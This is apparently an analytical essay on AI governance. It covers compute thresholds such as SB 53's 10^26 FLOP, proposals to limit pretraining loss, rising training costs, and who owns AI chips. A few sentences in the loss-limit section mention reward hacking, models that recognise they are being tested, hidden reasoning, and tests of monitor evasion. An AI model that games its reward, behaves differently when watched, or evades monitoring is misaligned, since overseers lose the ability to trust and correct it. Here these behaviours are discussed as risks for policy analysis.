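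The largest such change was reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks such as solving math problems or writing software, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers had used this method for years to make assistants polite and helpful, and from 2024 they used it to teach models to reason.

OpenAI's o1 is an early example. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o with additional training that took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a competition math benchmark. Epoch AI judges that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a clearer case, R1-Zero. Its score on a math competition rose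 from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

A law can respond by counting the operations in this phase, as SB 53 does. That helps when reinforcement learning takes a large share of the total, and the share was growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, it would go from a tenth of pretraining compute to matching it in less than half a year. Growth could not continue at that rate for long afterward, because the developer's total budget would limit it. But a total count weights all operations equally, and an operation in reasoning training had a much larger effect on capability than one in pretraining.

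Inference compute and tools make models even harder to compare by training compute, because both can change performance after training ends. A reasoning model's performance depends partly on how much inference compute the user buys. OpenAI's o3 did substantially better with tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to other software.

A model's total also often omits the compute behind distillation and synthetic data. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the compute. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of its pretraining budget, although Epoch AI considers that an extreme case. The European rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data and Biden's order did not, so the same model could have had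 a different total under each.

These changes affected the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Larger training runs contributed to both rates, but the gap is hard to explain by their size alone.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

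Until late 2026, outsiders could only estimate how large the leading companies' training runs were. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's models. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that outsiders usually overestimate the models' training compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning.

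Had training compute kept growing fourfold a year from GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP in March 2023, in line with earlier expectations, the leading models of mid-2026 would have used roughly 2×10^27. Anthropic stayed at or near the frontier with many models that used less than a twentieth of that.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might be able to remain at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even with no limits on its internal research. He attributed this to algorithmic progress, which had become the main source of growth in capability. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

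The word "most" limits what the disclosure proves. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He guessed that the models below the threshold were the earlier Opus versions. If he is right, SB 53 still covers the strongest models Anthropic has released. But the disclosure does establish that the threshold missed at least some models that were at the frontier when they came out, which is a serious failure for a rule meant to pick out frontier models.

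As a remedy, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a lower trigger of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which would match the European figure.

### Would pretraining loss work better?

If compute no longer predicts loss reliably, a regulator could measure loss directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), based a proposal on this idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, and Kaplan's article was a reply to it.

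Loss here is an average. For each token in a text that the model has not seen before, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. Better prediction lowers both numbers, whether it comes from more compute, better data or a better algorithm. A limit on loss would therefore not go out of date just because training became more efficient.

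Pachocki published OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code, and proposed "common limits" on perplexity and other measures. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of checking a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity, or loss, reached about 0.68 to 0.70.

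That range may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, loss would fall another 0.032, to 0.700, in two and a half months and reach the bottom of the range in four. The estimate is rough because it relies on a few models and a small set of held-out code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the sudden acceleration was an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted it.

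Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" but objected to basing a limit on it. His first objection, which OpenAI's own numbers support, is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. The table gives the values that 机器之心 took from the two companies' charts. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

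| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Loss figures cannot be compared between the two companies, because each used its own data and tokenization. But within each company, models with almost identical loss differ by 10 to 22 points. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan concluded that loss usually indicates the least a model can do and sets no maximum.

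Loss was still a partial guide to capability. Between Fable 5 and Anthropic's strongest internal model of November 2026, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 while the capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an internal model from August scored 1.6 points less than Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress in that period must have come from post-training, and that pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Loss is therefore a better guide when a company's gains come mainly from pretraining.

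Kaplan's second objection is that a company under a limit could easily let its pretraining loss get worse, because customers do not pay for a low loss and the finished product could stay just as good. Making a model score badly on a broad capability index is harder, since the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about it.

Kaplan also argued that limiting only pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a flaw in how it scores attempts can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan conceded that this is weak evidence for his argument, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.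 He also conceded that stronger pretraining can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which is OpenAI's main worry and a real argument for limiting pretraining.

Pachocki had already named several difficulties, including advances outside pretraining and comparison between companies. The comparison problem looks solvable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens and lowers the average per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove that effect, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover thought a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

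They worried more that companies would keep finding better algorithms under a limit and then advance very quickly once it ended. They still favored the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits. Kaplan's own alternative is similar. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. External evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

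### Which part failed

The fixed threshold failed most clearly. When Biden signed his order, 10^26 operations was more than any existing model had used, and the threshold was meant to cover the next generation. By 2026, some frontier models needed less. This was predictable in 2023, when it was already well known that the compute needed for a given capability was falling. Heim and Koessler listed this trend among the reasons to revise a threshold.

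The proxy itself failed more gradually. Training compute still predicts capability among models that share a method, such as the Llama models in Ho and colleagues' study. It fails when the models date from different times, or when one has had extensive reinforcement learning and the other has not. Regulators need to make these comparisons because a law applies to every developer for years. Counting only pretraining compute, as Heim and Koessler advised, would now make the proxy worse.

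Their central idea, the first filter, has held up better. A filter has to miss few important models and avoid burdening too many others, but it doesn't have to rank models correctly. Epoch AI still expected in 2025 that frontier capabilities would come from the developers who spend the most on compute. However, a lower threshold makes the filter less selective. By the worked example's arithmetic, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2,900 H100s for 100 days and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill's 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

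Sacks is right about the direction, because chips keep getting cheaper. His objection is much weaker against a rule that combines the compute threshold with a minimum developer size, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties and as Anthropic has proposed. The burden on a start-up also depends on what the threshold triggers. A short notification costs little, while a full program of evaluations and outside audits could cost a good deal.

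A lower threshold would also need revising. If the compute required for a given dangerous capability falls sixfold each year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would keep that capability covered for only about 1.3 more years. California's annual review and the Commission's power to change the European threshold are therefore essential to the filter, and a legislature that writes a threshold into law without such a process should expect the threshold to fail.

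Another option is to apply the filter to the developer. Epoch AI suggests regulating organizations partly because this avoids having to define which compute belongs to which model. A company's total R&D compute does not change when it shifts some of that compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or from one large run to many experiments, and Kaplan's account suggests that leading developers still need a great deal of it. This filter would miss a small developer that obtained a dangerous capability by learning from someone else's model, so regulators would still need capability tests.

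## The rising cost of staying at the frontier

A well-funded start-up can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, yet Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in one quarter of 2026. These are different costs, and people often confuse them when they debate the price of AI. The cost of a final training run covers only the computation that produces a given model. A developer's total spending on compute also includes experiments, failed runs and inference for customers. A third measure, the cost of a fixed capability such as GPT-4's, is the price of reaching that capability at a given date.

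Early AI governance researchers expected the cost of the final training run for a leading model to keep roughly tripling each year, and inferred that rules for the largest runs would spare small developers. By late 2026, the evidence of rising costs was much stronger for total compute spending than for the final run alone.

### How to price a training run

A developer that buys chips for one run still owns them when the run ends, so the purchase price overstates what the run cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charged each run only for the value its chips lost in the meantime, an accounting method called amortization. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. The researchers put that improvement at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%, which gives

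value at start = purchase price × e^(−0.32 × years since the chip became available)

cost of run ≈ value at start × chip-years used × 0.32

A one-year-old chip is therefore worth 72% of its original price. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example used 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 7,900 chip-years. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, buying the cluster would cost $1.16 billion, but the cluster would lose only about $100 million of its value during the run. Renting at $2 per chip-hour would cost $140 million.

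The gap was even wider for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimated that its hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the amortized cost of the final training run was $40 million, including electricity. The purchase price is the better guide to who can enter the field by building a cluster, but what a company gives up by training one more model is closer to the amortized cost.

The researchers applied the method to 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. On average, AI chips accounted for 44% of a training run's cost, other server components for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). The rate was about 3 when models trained on Google's own chips were excluded. Outsiders have to guess what those chips cost because Google does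 not sell them.

As a check, they also multiplied each run's chip-hours by the rental prices of the time. These estimates were about twice as high on average, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. The estimates still grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, the researchers also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff. Staff costs, including their company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total. The hardware cost of the whole development effort rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4.

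These totals are probably too low. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a factor of about ten, although some of that compute went to research that served no particular model. Cottier and colleagues also left out training data, loan interest and most of the data center. Leaving out the data center could make a large difference, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that servers account for only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center.

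### Why the newer figure is 3.5

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year. Two of Epoch AI's other figures allow a check. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

An older estimate of 1.35 for the hardware gain gives 3.7, which is close to 3.5. This check shows only that the figures are consistent with one another, because outsiders generally work out a run's cost from an estimate of its compute. If they overestimate the compute, they overestimate the cost too.

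The choice of models probably explains part of the difference between growth of 2.4 and 3.5 times a year. Cottier and colleagues included all kinds of AI models since the mid-2010s, while Epoch AI's compute trend covers only language models since 2020. Starting from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, growth of 2.4 times a year leads to a training run costing about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, which is how Cottier and colleagues reached their forecast of a billion dollars. Growth of 3.5 times a year leads to $4.7 billion.

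### The forecasts of 2018 and 2022

The earliest widely cited trend was even steeper. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. It had increased more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

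OpenAI expected cost to limit the growth in compute eventually but thought absolute limits were far away. The hardware for the largest runs then cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Tenfold annual growth in compute would close that gap quickly. If the hardware for one run cost $5 million in 2018, and the compute a dollar could buy grew by a factor of 1.35 a year, the cost of a run would multiply by 7.4 each year. A single run would need the world's entire annual hardware budget after about six years, in 2024.

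Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) how long such growth could last. AI Impacts, the forecasting research group that published his article, cited him for the view that the trend would reach physical and financial limits within the decade.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the case in more detail in 2022. They argued that cost, chip supply and the engineering difficulty of very large training runs would all slow the trend. They calculated that by 2026, a run that followed the 2018 trend would cost more than the annual output of the US economy. They concluded that AI progress in the next decade could not rely on ever more computing power alone.

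They were right about the rate. With the same assumptions as above, the 2018 trend implies that the hardware for the largest run would have cost around $75 billion by March 2023, compared with an estimated $800 million for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, compared with every 3.4 months in the 2018 trend. Over eight years, tenfold annual growth multiplies compute by 100 million, and fivefold growth by about 390,000.

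Costs did keep rising, however, because compute for the largest training runs grew much faster than chips got cheaper. A policymaker in 2018 would have been right to plan for rising costs, but would have been wrong by a factor of almost a hundred if they had planned for a particular sum five years later.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to offer a counterexample. Its model V3 scored close to the best American general-purpose models on many benchmarks, and DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.6 million. The company calculated this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million H800 chip-hours it had used by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

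DeepSeek stated in its technical report that its figure for the final training run excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster. At the illustrative price of $40,000 per chip, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have cost about $80 million. The experiments are harder to price, but if the final run took the same share of R&D compute as Denain and Wu estimated for Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%), DeepSeek's R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $46 million. That is several times the published figure, though still small by American standards.

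Even if the $5.6 million figure is accepted as stated, it fits the expected fall in the cost of a fixed capability. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation of six operations per active weight per token gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, 21 months after GPT-4's release. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls almost sevenfold in 21 months, and if it falls sixfold a year, it falls 23-fold. V3 was clearly more capable than the original GPT-4, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen by more than a factor of six, but this is still consistent with the earlier trend.

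V3 also did not set the frontier, since OpenAI had shown its reasoning model o1 three months earlier. DeepSeek demonstrated that a skilled follower could get close to the leaders with a cheap final training run, but V3 provides little evidence about the cost of being the leader.

### Outside estimates may be too high

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is a more serious problem for the premise. A run of that size uses at most five times GPT-4's training compute. At a gain of 49% a year, chip performance per dollar would have roughly quadrupled in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and late 2026, so a run just below 10^26 FLOP would cost $50 million by the method of Cottier and colleagues, only about a quarter more than GPT-4's. Even at the highest rental prices of 2026, it would cost less than $250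 million, still far below a billion dollars.

Epoch AI's fivefold trend, extended from GPT-4, reaches almost 6×10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Part of the discrepancy arises because the trend follows the models with the most training compute, which are not always the most capable. The disclosure also does not cover OpenAI, Google or xAI. But McCandlish's statement that outsiders usually overestimate Claude's training compute is a reason to doubt the trend itself.

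An error in compute estimates distorts the growth rate only if it grows over the years. Suppose that outsiders estimated GPT-4's compute correctly in 2023 but were overestimating the largest runs tenfold by late 2026. Training compute would then have grown 2.6 times a year instead of five, and the cost of a run 1.7 times a year instead of 3.4. For costs to have stayed flat, the estimates for late 2026 would have to be about 70 times too high.

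The cost of the largest runs has probably risen, but nobody outside the companies knows well how fast. A developer that wants a frontier model, but not necessarily the largest one, quite possibly pays little more for the final run than it would have in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Anthropic seems to have needed far less for most of the models it released in 2026.

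### What developers actually spend

Data on total compute spending are much better, because Anthropic published audited figures as it prepared to go public. Josh You compares $433 million for all of 2023 with nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

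*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to inference for paying customers. The spending therefore mainly reflects the cost of developing frontier models rather than the popularity of Anthropic's products.

"Most" means at least $4.45 billion in six months, enough for about thirty runs like the $140 million one in the worked example. At an annual rate, that is more than twenty times Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023. Even if that whole bill had gone to R&D, the company's R&D compute spending must have grown at least threefold a year since. This is the strongest evidence that staying at the frontier has become more expensive, and it does not depend on estimates of the size of a training run.

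The bill nearly doubled again in the third quarter, to $9.86 billion, according to the investor-research firm Sacra. That brought the total for the first nine months of 2026 to $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The share that went to serving customers may have changed in that quarter, when revenue grew by 47% to $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

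Higher prices also accounted for some of the increase. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than multi-year contracts. The company did not state the premium. Even if it paid double for the short-term compute, all of the quarter's compute would have cost about $7.4 billion at long-term prices, a third more than the roughly $5.6 billion it spent in the second quarter.

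Compute now takes a far larger part of the budget than staff. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter, about 15% of its combined spending on staff and compute. Cottier and colleagues found a staff share of 29% to 49%, but the comparison is loose because they counted only the researchers and computing behind one model. Still, it suggests that a new competitor could not make up for a lack of chips by hiring well.

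### How long spending can grow

Lohn and Musser's argument applies to these bills too. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year from $40 billion, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts expected 2026 capital spending by all the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, at nearly $700 billion. Anthropic's spending growth will therefore have to slow within a few years unless the economy changes a great deal.

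Investors have so far been willing to pay. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan. Suppliers share the risk. In a $63 billion arrangement announced in October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone fund a new company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) took Anthropic's expansion as evidence that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

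The reserves funding this growth are shrinking, however. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, further growth would depend on borrowing, new investors or rising revenue. Cottier and colleagues had already named investment as a possible bottleneck in their own summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). They wrote that developers would struggle to raise the money unless investors believed the returns justified the cost.

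There is also a technical reason to expect a change around 2027. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. A longer run performs more operations on the same chips, so it costs more without requiring the developer to buy more. But a run of more than about nine months is usually a mistake, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027 if the trend continues, though the confidence interval spans August 2025 to September 2029.

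Once training runs stop getting longer, a developer can accept slower growth in training compute or buy more chips. Fivefold annual growth in compute requires 3.6 times as much chip capacity each year while runs are lengthening, and five times as much afterward. After allowing for better chips, hardware purchases for the largest run would have to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year instead of 2.4. The upfront cost, which matters most to a newcomer, would therefore rise faster.

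### The same capability for less

Leading developers' costs are rising, but better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of any capability that already exists. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms cut this cost by a factor of 6 each year, and Epoch AI estimates that better chips cut it by a factor of 1.49. Together, these estimates imply that the cost falls by a factor of 6 × 1.49, or about 9, each year.

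A capability that requires a $140 million training run today would then cost about $16 million in a year and $1.8 million in two. Epoch AI has also used a lower estimate for algorithmic progress, threefold with a range of 2 to 6. The table shows costs under both estimates, along with the cost of 10^26 FLOP itself, which only better chips reduce.

| Years from now | 10^26 FLOP | Same capability, algorithms improve 3x a year | Same capability, algorithms improve 6x a year |
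|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | $94 million | $31 million | $16 million |
| 2 | $63 million | $7 million | $1.8 million |
| 3 | $42 million | $1.6 million | $0.2 million |

A real follower may save less than this. The hardware gain measures what buyers of new chips get for their money, and followers that rent chips may not benefit soon, since H100 rental prices rose during 2026. Without the hardware gain, the capability would still cost $23 million after a year at the sixfold rate. The table also covers only the final run, so a follower that has to work out the leaders' methods must also pay for experiments, as DeepSeek did. But a follower that trains on a stronger model's outputs may pay much less.

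### Why both trends can hold

The two calculations have one term in common:

yearly rise in the cost of the largest run = growth in training compute ÷ hardware gain = 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability = algorithmic gain × hardware gain = 6 × 1.49 ≈ 9

Algorithmic progress does not reduce the cost of the largest training run. A developer that discovers a method six times as efficient can build last year's model with a sixth of the operations, or use the same number to build a better model. Competition strongly favors the better model, because customers can buy last year's capability more cheaply elsewhere. Chips improve by 49% a year, so as long as developers increase training compute faster than that, the largest runs get more expensive no matter how fast algorithms advance.

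Axios describes the rise in total spending as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Cheaper computation makes more experiments worth running and more products worth selling. The same thing can happen inside a single company. Anthropic appears to have kept many of its final runs fairly small while its R&D spending multiplied, so its savings on those runs did not make frontier development cheaper overall.

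Whether rising frontier costs keep small companies exempt from a rule depends on how the rule sets its threshold. A start-up that wants to keep up with Anthropic needs billions of dollars for R&D compute, so a rule that applies above, say, $1 billion of such spending a year would exempt almost every small company in 2026. A rule that applies to any run above 10^26 FLOP becomes more likely to cover small companies each year, because the cost of a run that size falls by about a third annually.

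## Who owns and who uses the computing power

Very few companies can spend billions of dollars on compute each year, so it is no surprise that a few firms own most of the world's AI chips. But the largest owners and the leading developers are often different companies, and "concentration" of compute can mean at least four things:

- ownership: what share of the world's AI compute the largest owners hold
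- use: what share the largest developers have available, whether they own it or rent it
- location: which countries the chips are in
- capable developers: how many organizations could train a frontier model

Ownership and use of computing power can shift toward different parties. G42, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi, owns the Stargate data center under construction in the United Arab Emirates, and OpenAI will use it. Each chip installed there raises the share of computing power that G42 owns, the share that OpenAI uses and the share located in the Emirates, but doesn't add a frontier developer.

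### The compute divide

Hwang, and later Sastry and colleagues, pointed to large technology companies' control of compute. Another early worry was that universities would fall behind. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used the term "compute divide" for the gap in access to computing power between large firms and less prestigious universities, and tried to measure its effect on research.

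In 2012, a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and GPUs soon became essential to AI research. Ahmed and Wahed treated this shift as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used the conferences outside AI, which the shift had barely affected, to estimate who would have published at AI conferences without it.

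Compared with this estimate, the technology firms among the world's 500 largest companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, a large effect given that they averaged only 23 a year per computer science conference. The top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

The comparison rules out the general growth of computer science as an explanation, but it does not show that compute was the cause. Large firms also had more data and paid much higher salaries, and they hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Ahmed and Wahed's evidence for compute in particular is that the wording of the papers shows large technology firms worked more on deep learning. Elite universities complicate the compute explanation because they gained almost as much without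 the computers that firms had. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that these universities gained by working with firms, supplying trained scientists in return for access to computers and data.

The study gives good evidence that AI research became more concentrated after 2012, but weaker evidence that unequal access to compute was the reason. It measures publications, so it cannot show who owned the chips.

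### Five companies own most of it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, Meta had about a tenth, and the other three together had a little over a third.

Companies rarely publish how many chips they own. Epoch AI uses chipmakers' revenue and chip prices to estimate how many chips were sold, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia regularly reports what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, and financial analysts estimate how much each one buys. Epoch AI also compares its results with the buyers' capital spending. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia chips were taking a shrinking part of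 Meta's budget during an AI boom.

The five companies accounted for a little over 55% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Their share of all AI compute is higher, mainly because Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which Epoch AI counts entirely as theirs. The definition of an owner is loose, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some data centers and that other data centers are collateral for loans.

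It is unclear whether the 71% has risen since. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew by 22% in the quarter ending in January 2026, led by smaller customers. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Until recently, all of those chips would have gone to Google, but some now go to Anthropic, partly through the leasing company that Blackstone and three banks are funding.

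### The developers that use it

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer company that specializes in AI computing. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

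| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
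| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

Each developer's share of the computing power in use depends on how long new chips take to install. If chips start running three months after they are sold, 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were, which makes OpenAI's share about 15% and the five developers' combined share 51%. Epoch AI therefore puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% and the five developers' combined share at "probably" less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, open models, and systems such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

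The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the conversion. With its share of servers and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. A likely mix of old and new chips comes to about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

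1,900 megawatts × 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents

The published median is slightly lower, partly because the full model includes older, less efficient chips. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, is 1.64 million.

The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. For Google and Meta, outsiders have to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to its frontier AI division.

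The use of computing power appears to be concentrating quickly. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027. He expected the two to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. His figure for 2026 may be a little high. He assumed that the world adds 30 gigawatts and that each company grows from about 2 gigawatts to more than 5. If each reached exactly 5, they would take only 20% of the new capacity together. To take 30%, each would need to reach about 6.5.

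Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation:

future share = current share × (developers' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^years

If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Patel's forecast is faster because new chips deliver three to five times as much performance per watt as the previous generation, and the two companies are buying a large part of the new capacity. Both forecasts assume that recent growth rates continue for years. As the two companies' share rises, less of the world's compute will remain for them to take over, so their growth will have to slow toward the world's.

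### The countries that host it

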